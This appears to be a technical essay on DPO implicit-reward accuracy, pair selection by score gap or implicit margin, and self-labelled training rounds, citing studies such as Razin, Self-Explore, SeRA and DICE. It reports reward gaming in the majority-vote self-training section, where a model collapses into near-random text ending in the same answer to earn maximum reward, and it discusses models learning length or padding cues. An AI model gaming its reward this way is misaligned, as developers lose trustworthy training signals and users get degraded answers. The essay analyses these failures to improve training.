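The maths results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on held-out pairs. The implicit reward was right on 97 per cent of held-out maths pairs but close to chance on maths pairs from another source. The explicit reward model, trained on the same pairs as the implicit one, got nearly all of the second dataset right, so bad labels or excessive difficulty can't be the reason.

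In the third row, by contrast, the implicit reward was ten points better than the explicit model on maths and code after training on chat, so it doesn't generalise worse to everything. Lin and colleagues' main comparison used chat, web answers and summaries, where a change of wording may matter more than a change of subject. The two studies' results also conflict on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback-style data, where Lin and colleagues found hardly any difference between the implicit reward and the explicit model.

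A reward accuracy near one is also unusual on new chat pairs. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and reached 56.8 per cent on held-out pairs with their best method, or 52.0 per cent after corrupting 40 per cent of the training pairs. Their method skips pairs whose gradient points against the average of the other pairs in the batch. This should remove many wrong labels, but it would also remove pairs that contradict a shared cue and could correct the model's reliance on it.

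A model can rank paraphrases poorly and still answer well. In the synonym example, the combined probability of the agreeing word and its synonym rises from 90 to 95 per cent, so the model agrees more reliably, though it now favours one wording. Self-generated pairs on unseen questions use the same wording as the model's own answers. The weakness matters most when a developer uses the implicit reward to judge text from other sources, or from a later version of the model whose style has changed.

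### Recognising a solution without being able to find one

Razin and colleagues tested an earlier suggestion that the implicit reward does worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. Its reward accuracy was 100 per cent on the training pairs and 99.3 per cent on the test pairs, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0. Yet the model produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

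Reward accuracy measures only the change from the reference model, which explains how this is possible. If every correct answer has a margin of δ over every wrong one, training has multiplied the odds of a correct answer by

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With δ at 0.5 and beta at 0.1, this factor is about 148. A model that started with one chance in a billion would end with only about one in seven million. Razin and colleagues prove in general that a model can achieve a perfect ranking with a given margin without improving by more than this factor.

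Self-generated pairs can't produce such an extreme case, because a question yields a pair only if the model has solved it at least once. If the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, the same factor of 148 raises its success rate to 60 per cent. Even a margin of 0.05 between all correct and all wrong solutions would raise a success rate of one third to 45 per cent.

This suggests another interpretation of the whole-solution run on MATH in Self-Explore. Reward accuracy had reached one on the training pairs, but DPO hardly changed the share of correct samples on the test problems. So the separation between correct and incorrect solutions in the training pairs can't have carried over, even weakly, to all the solutions the model might write to new problems. The figures don't show whether the model had memorised its training questions or had moved probability to solutions unlike those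 in the pairs. Measuring reward accuracy on pairs from unseen questions would help distinguish these explanations.

### What theory promises for new questions

Im and Li (2024) prove in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* that DPO can generalise to unseen questions under strict conditions. Their guiding example is a dataset of questions about whether a model would make a given statement, such as "I enjoy taking large risks". To teach caution, the developer marks "Yes" as the better answer for cautious statements and "No" for risky ones.

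In the theory there are K such values, each with one cluster of statements that fit it and one of statements that don't. The developer draws Q statements independently from each cluster, 2KQ in total. All statements in a cluster share one chosen answer and one rejected answer, each a single token. Different values may share answer tokens only to a limited extent. The model represents different values by directions at right angles to each other, and its representations of statements in the same cluster lie close together. Training changes only the model's last layer.

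Under these conditions, all training pairs have positive margins, with high probability, from the very start of training. The margins grow more slowly the more values there are, because each value makes up a smaller share of the data. At a later time, which is proportional to K, every training margin lies between about 0.03 and 1.1, and the share of new statements with a margin of zero or less is at most

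$$2KQ^2\,e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

This limit rises in proportion to the number of values and eventually falls as the number of samples per cluster, Q, grows. Even for a single value, it drops below 100 per cent only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion, so it is far too loose to use as a forecast. Im and Li also derive a tighter version, and they check the direction of the effect by training all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on 1 to 16 values. With more values, the margins grew more slowly on both training and test statements.

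In Im and Li's theory, reward accuracy saturates at once and the model still generalises, so fast saturation alone doesn't prove poor generalisation. But the new statements in their theory always come with answers seen in training. Razin and colleagues point out that this differs from their own theorem, in which the test answers are new and accuracy stays at chance. Maths problems fall somewhere in between, because a new problem needs a new solution, but most of that solution's words and many of its steps will have appeared in earlier solutions.

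Wills and colleagues drop the assumptions about clusters and single-token answers, and ask what a low DPO loss implies. Let L be the average loss over the whole population of pairs, P the reward accuracy over the same population, and L\* and P\* the best possible values of each. They show that

$$P^* - P \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,(L - L^*)}$$

If the labels never conflict, L\* is zero and P\* is one, so a loss of 0.02 guarantees a reward accuracy of at least 80 per cent. The loss must be averaged over new pairs, because a low training loss is not enough if the model has memorised its training pairs. Wills and colleagues also warn that reward accuracy alone doesn't establish that a model's answers have improved.

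### Many pairs from few questions

Guarantees of this kind usually assume that training examples are drawn independently, but several pairs on the same question are not independent. In Im and Li's theory, a repeated question adds nothing to Q because its representation is the same each time. Wills and colleagues assume that two answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. Two random samples from one model meet this assumption, but a developer breaks it by keeping only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, or by picking the two most different solutions.

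A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If each question has k pairs and the correlation between pairs on the same question is ρ, then n pairs carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In Self-Explore, DeepSeek-Math had about six GSM8K pairs per question. At an assumed correlation of 0.5, its 38,872 pairs would be worth about 11,400 independent ones, and at a correlation of 1 only as many as there are questions. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so in the worst case it would be about 2.4 times as large as the number of pairs suggests. That is a real loss, but not enough to make generalisation hopeless.

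The same correction applies to the test set. If reward accuracy is 90 per cent on 1,200 pairs from 200 unseen questions, the standard error is 0.9 points if the pairs are independent and 2.1 points if the model ranks either all or none of the pairs on each question correctly. These theorems cover only new examples from the same source, so correcting for sample size does not make the result apply to questions of a different kind from those in training.

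### When the majority vote is wrong

Reward accuracy on unseen questions measures how often the model agrees with the labels, which can be wrong. Suppose a developer labels all pairs by majority vote and the majority is wrong on a fifth of the questions. A model that always gives the majority answer the higher reward would have a reward accuracy of one on unseen questions, even though training would have pushed it towards the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions.

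Repeated training on such labels can have much worse results. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems without an answer key. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward of one if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32. The researchers used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, so there were no preference pairs from which to compute reward accuracy.

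At first the method worked nearly as well as training with the correct answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on three competition tests. But on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the training reward and the distance from the starting model jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. When all samples give the same answer, they all match the majority and get the maximum training reward.

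DPO on a fixed set of majority-vote pairs can't reward this trick, because the labels predate training and the preferred answer differs from problem to problem. The risk returns when the developer samples and labels new pairs after every round, because the model then influences the labels it trains on.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that version, in which DPO trains on freshly sampled and labelled pairs at each step. They separate two kinds of wrong label. The sampled majority may differ from the answer that the model gives most often, which is bad luck, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. For questions with two possible answers, if the model is right with probability ρ, the chance of bad luck in m samples is at most

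$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

Drawing more samples per question therefore reduces labelling errors due to chance, but makes errors more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, going from one sample to 33 cuts the chance of a wrong label from 40 to about 12 per cent. If it is right 40 per cent of the time, the same change raises the chance from 60 to about 88 per cent. Wang and colleagues' bound on the loss under the true labels includes a term for the share of questions with a wrong majority, which stays fixed however many samples or pairs the developer collects. The bound also assumes that pairs are independent, so it has the same difficulty when there are many pairs per question.

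Their remedy addresses only the bad luck. When the vote on a question is split, their method makes the update more cautious by giving more weight to pairs that the current model already ranks in the labelled order. The method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The reference model is the model from the previous step, so all margins return to zero at every step. Reward accuracy would therefore reflect only the latest update, not how far the model has drifted since the start.

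Wang and colleagues conclude that in general one can't tell a confident but wrong majority from a confident and correct one without outside information. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. This would have caught the collapse on DAPO, though it would not have corrected any of the labels.

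## Choosing pairs by the gap between the two answers

If reward accuracy saturates because the two answers in a pair are too easy to tell apart, an obvious remedy is to train on pairs that are harder to separate. The results of *More is Less* suggest this could help, since its safest models were trained on moderately separable pairs. Other researchers have also selected pairs by the gap between the answers, but some keep pairs that others discard. None of the five studies below reports reward accuracy during training among its main results, so they are evidence about which pairs improve a model and only indirect evidence about saturation.

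### Two ways to measure the gap

The score gap is the difference between the scores an outside reward model gives the two answers, so it does not depend on the model in training. The implicit margin is the margin in the DPO loss. It is zero for every pair when a run begins, so selecting pairs by it requires computing it with a model that has already been through DPO.

A small score gap means the reward model rates the answers about equally. A small implicit margin means DPO has shifted the log-probabilities of both answers by similar amounts. The answers may be equally good, or they may differ in a way the model hasn't learnt. If the implicit margin is negative, either the model or the label is wrong about the pair.

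### The best and worst of many samples

A common way to make self-generated pairs is to sample five answers per question, score them, and pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more samples help. They used questions from UltraFeedback and two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a base version with supervised training and an instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2 per cent with 5 samples per question to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

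To find out why, they drew 200 samples per question and calculated the mean µ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They picked seven answers: the best, the worst, and those closest to µ - 2σ, µ - σ, µ, µ + σ and µ + 2σ. They then trained each of the four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows some results for the instruction-tuned Llama, which began at 23.8 per cent. The gaps involving the best or worst answer are estimates that assume normally distributed scores.

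| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ + 2σ | µ + σ | 1σ | 34.6% |
| µ | µ - 2σ | 2σ | 38.8% |
| µ + σ | µ - σ | 2σ | 43.7% |
| µ + 2σ | µ | 2σ | 47.8% |
| µ + 2σ | µ - 2σ | 4σ | 48.2% |
| Best | µ - 2σ | 4.7σ | 48.1% |
| µ + 2σ | Worst | 4.7σ | 42.6% |
| Best | Worst | 5.5σ | 43.1% |

Pairs with a small gap gave poor results, but the gap alone does not predict the win rate. At a gap of 2σ, the win rate ranged from 38.8 to 47.8 per cent depending on how good the chosen answer was. At 4.7σ, it dropped by more than five points when the rejected answer was the worst of the 200. Using the worst answer therefore seems to be harmful in itself, perhaps because that answer is often broken in an obvious way, or so rare that the model gains little by avoiding it. The size of the effect depends on the model. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, rejecting the worst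 answer instead of the one at µ - 2σ lowered the win rate by only 0.7 points when the chosen answer was the best one and 1.7 points when it was at µ + 2σ.

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the answer at µ - 2σ and choosing either the answer at µ + 2σ or the best one. All four models did best with a rejected answer at µ - 2σ, but the exact position hardly matters for Llama. When the best answer was chosen, Llama's win rate was between 47.7 and 48.1 per cent for rejected answers at µ, µ - σ and µ - 2σ. For practical use, they suggest choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They call the worst of five a stand-in for µ - 2σ, but with normally distributed scores it would lie at about µ - 1.2σ on average, which should work just as well for Llama. Under this rule, win rates mostly kept rising as the number of samples increased to 200.

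They blame overfitting for the poor results with the worst answers, and argue that a huge score gap saturates the DPO loss. But that loss depends on the implicit margin, not the outside scores, and the margin starts at zero however far apart the scores are. The training loss they recorded fell furthest for pairs of the best and worst answers and barely moved when the best answer was paired with the one at µ + 2σ. The µ + 2σ pairs, which the model fitted most slowly, also gave nearly the worst win rate, 25.9 per cent, so making pairs harder to fit does not by itself improve results.

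### Keeping the smallest implicit margins

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) selected pairs from existing preference datasets instead of a model's own samples. They measured each pair's margin with a DPO-trained Llama 3 model, with its supervised version as the reference model, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They then used these pairs to train a different model, Tülu 3 8B, which had received only supervised training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SDPO is a rival method that favours pairs with a large margin and low uncertainty in a reward model.

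| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Lowest-margin tenth | SDPO's tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork (77,000) | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

The lead over a random tenth of the pairs is only 7 to 11 of the 805 prompts on each of the four datasets, and it is convincing mainly because it appears on all of them. SDPO never beat random selection.

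Qi and colleagues justify their rule by noting that, among pairs with margins of zero or more, the DPO gradient gives the most weight to those near zero. However, that weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, not under the model that selected the pairs.

The rule also doesn't necessarily keep the pairs with margins closest to zero, because it sorts by the signed margin and so puts the most negative first. If the selecting model ranks the rejected answer higher in more than a tenth of the pairs, every pair that the rule keeps has a negative margin. This is quite likely on such data, since implicit rewards in Razin and colleagues' experiments contradicted about a third of the labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The lowest tenth would then contain the labels that the selecting model contradicts most strongly, some of them instructive and some wrong.

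A further test on SHP suggests that wrong labels are common among the pairs with the very smallest margins. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models and measured how often these scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard test. Training on the lowest-margin 5 per cent of SHP gave an accuracy of 62.8 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for the lowest 10 per cent and 71.1 per cent for the lowest 15 per cent. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the first result, because 5 per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, while training on 7,700 low-margin pairs from Skywork gave 75.9 per cent.

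### Keeping the largest implicit margins

Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *SeRA*. They train for three rounds, the first with ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback. Before each later round, they use the current model to measure every pair's margin, drop the 30 per cent with the smallest margins, and replace them with new pairs that the model has written and labelled by its own implicit reward. They argue that networks learn clear, widespread patterns before they memorise exceptions, so pairs whose margins are still small after a round are more likely to have ambiguous or wrong labels.

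Claude 3 compared the trained models' answers to the AlpacaEval questions with those of the same models before DPO. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, won 74.2 per cent of comparisons with SeRA and 64.5 per cent with repeated DPO. Pythia 2.8B won 70.7 per cent with SeRA and 63.2 per cent with repeated DPO. Mistral-7B did slightly better with repeated DPO, winning 89.0 per cent, than with SeRA, winning 86.9 per cent. Mistral reached 92.7 per cent when Ko and colleagues added many more self-written pairs.

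Even without those new pairs, selection raised TinyLlama's win rate on Anthropic's dialogues from 63.0 to 65.4 per cent. The new pairs added another 0.7 points. SeRA's lead grew when Ko and colleagues randomly swapped the labels on 20 or 40 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs, which supports their argument about wrong labels.

They also report that TinyLlama's implicit rewards correlated less with answer length after training on the pairs with large margins than after training on all pairs. This is surprising, since a model that has learnt to favour long answers gives large margins to pairs with a long chosen answer. The test covered one small model and one cue, length, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with other models or cues.

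### A third gap, from hints

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also prefer closer pairs in *G-Zero*, but they measure the gap differently. One model writes a question and a hint. A second model answers the question with and without the hint, and the hinted answer becomes the chosen one. The gap, called Hint-δ, is how much the hint lowers the average log-probability per token of the unhinted answer. It measures how much the hint changes the model's predictions, not whether the hinted answer is better.

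Huang and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the lowest Hint-δ. They expect pairs whose answers are far apart to teach obvious differences and to pull the model too far from the reference model. They also suspect that a hint with a large effect often gives away the answer. They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, averaging seven scores for chat, instruction-following and competition mathematics.

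| Pairs kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.95 |
| Lower half | 34.96 |
| Middle, from the 20th to the 80th percentile | 34.40 |
| Upper half | 34.04 |
| All | 34.65 |

Training on the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps scored only 0.3 points higher than training without selection, and the half with the larger gaps did best on chat. Separate filters had already removed repetitive answers and any chosen answer more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one, so selection by gap had fewer crude cues left to remove.

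### One question, eight answers

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the question "Why do many leaves turn yellow in autumn?" An outside reward model scores each answer, and an earlier round of DPO provides an implicit reward for each, which tends to be higher for long answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Outside score | Implicit reward | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and short | 8 | 0.5 | 60 |
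| B: correct and detailed | 9 | 1.6 | 200 |
| C: correct but incomplete | 6 | 0.6 | 100 |
| D: wrong cause, short | 4 | -0.2 | 50 |
| E: vague | 5 | 0.9 | 150 |
| F: wrong cause, padded | 3 | 2.0 | 300 |
| G: correct, one sentence | 7 | -0.4 | 30 |
| H: repeats itself | 0 | 0.1 | 250 |

The difficulty-based rule and SeRA's rule for old pairs normally rank pairs across a whole dataset. Here they choose among the 28 possible pairs for this question, with labels from the outside score.

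| Rule | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst outside score | B | H |
| Best score, and worst of five random answers (here A to E) | B | D |
| Smallest signed implicit margin | G | F |
| Largest implicit margin (SeRA, old pairs) | B | G |
| Highest and lowest implicit reward (SeRA, new pairs) | F | G |

With only eight samples, the answers nearest to µ + 2σ and µ - 2σ are also B and H. G-Zero's rule doesn't apply because there are no hints.

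The pair with the smallest signed margin ranks G above F, while the model's own labels rank F above G. The outside score is right here, so training on the smallest-margin pair corrects the model's preference for padding, while training on the self-labelled pair strengthens it. If the outside score were wrong about these two answers, the effects would be reversed. SeRA's rule for old pairs chooses two correct answers that differ mainly in length, so the model could learn to write longer answers even if the label is correct.

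### Why the results disagree

Very close pairs do badly because their labels are often wrong. If outside scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality and both are normally distributed, the higher-scoring answer is really better in about 76 per cent of pairs with a gap of 1σ, 92 per cent at 2σ and 99.7 per cent at 4σ. Beyond that, a wider gap can hardly improve the labels, but it can still add superficial differences between the answers. This matches Xiao and colleagues' results, which rise and then plateau, and those in ICON², where moderately strong steering worked best.

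The two rules based on implicit margins are harder to reconcile. The choice of model used to measure the margin doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Qi and colleagues selected pairs with three different models and got RewardBench scores between 74.9 and 75.9 per cent. Ko and colleagues found that the sets of pairs selected with different models overlapped by at least 83 per cent (pairs in both sets as a share of pairs in either), whereas random sets of the same size would overlap by about 54 per cent. If the models in the two studies also ranked pairs alike, the tenth that Qi and colleagues keep would lie entirely within the 30 per cent that Ko and colleagues drop.

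The amount of data and the stage of training differ more. Ko and colleagues train for a full round on all the pairs before dropping any, and then keep most of them. SDPO, which also favours large margins, keeps only a tenth, probably the most obvious pairs. Low-margin pairs may also be useful in a first round, when the model has learnt nothing from them yet, and mostly noise later. One could test this by sorting a dataset into tenths by implicit margin, training the same model on each tenth, and recording reward accuracy on unseen questions.

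That would also show whether harder pairs slow saturation. They may not, since Self-Explore's step-level pairs compare continuations from the same point in a solution and reward accuracy still quickly reached one.

### New pairs each round, labelled by the model itself

A developer can also sample new pairs every round instead of changing the loss to make up for outdated ones, but the new pairs need labels. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward to label them. Its method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the log-ratio between this model and its previous reference model gives each answer's implicit reward. The answer with the highest reward becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. DPO on 9,600 pairs then produces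 the next model, with the model that wrote the answers as the new reference.

Two rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent for Zephyr and from 18.2 to 27.6 per cent for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues kept training Zephyr on old pairs, its win rate reached 13.4 per cent and then fell to 5.0. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, against 62.4 per cent for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues had found an explicit reward model more useful for later rounds, though they used a smaller Gemma model.

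Labelling in this way can amplify a shared cue. Suppose the implicit reward and length are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. The longer of two random answers then gets the higher reward about 60 per cent of the time. But if the developer pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, the chosen answer is longer in about 78 per cent of pairs. The next round therefore trains on a stronger length cue than the implicit reward contained, and the resulting model labels the round after that. In DICE's first round, before any correction, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones.

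Self-labelled pairs should also make reward accuracy saturate quickly. An answer is labelled as chosen because the previous round of training raised its log-probability more than that of the rejected answer. If the model's parameters move a little further in the same direction, the chosen answer's log-probability should again rise more in nearly every pair, so nearly all the margins become positive at once. Reward accuracy could then be close to one even though GPT-4o disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels. Chen and colleagues did not test this prediction, which follows from the small-step approximation used earlier.

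DICE has two safeguards. The first subtracts a fixed amount per character from each answer's implicit reward before picking the pair. The amount is set so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. In the example with eight answers, a penalty of 0.01 per word would replace the pair F over G with A over H. The second safeguard, experience replay, mixes in pairs from the original dataset. The table shows Zephyr after one round.

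| Training pairs | Length correction | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New only | No | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| New only | Yes | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| Half new, half old | No | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| Half new, half old | Yes | 19.0% | 1,848 |

Most of the improvement came from the length correction. Replay without the correction raised the win rate but didn't shorten the answers, and adding replay to the correction barely raised the win rate in this round. Doubling the penalty without replay cut the average length to 876 and lowered the win rate to 14.4 per cent, presumably because shortness had become the new cue.

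The correction also equalises only the average length, and it does not affect tone, format or stock phrases. Chosen answers could still be much longer on half of the questions and much shorter on the rest. Replay can counter a cue that emerges during self-labelling, because the old labels came from GPT-4's scores rather than the model's implicit reward, but it cannot remove a cue that the model learnt from the old pairs. SeRA has a similar weakness. From the third round it blends the implicit rewards of the last two rounds, but both come from models that began with the same data.

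Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds. An accumulating cue could be one reason, and a developer could check for it by using an answer key or an outside judge to label a small sample of the new pairs each round. If the implicit reward matches those labels less and less often while reward accuracy stays near one, the model is learning mainly from its own mistakes.
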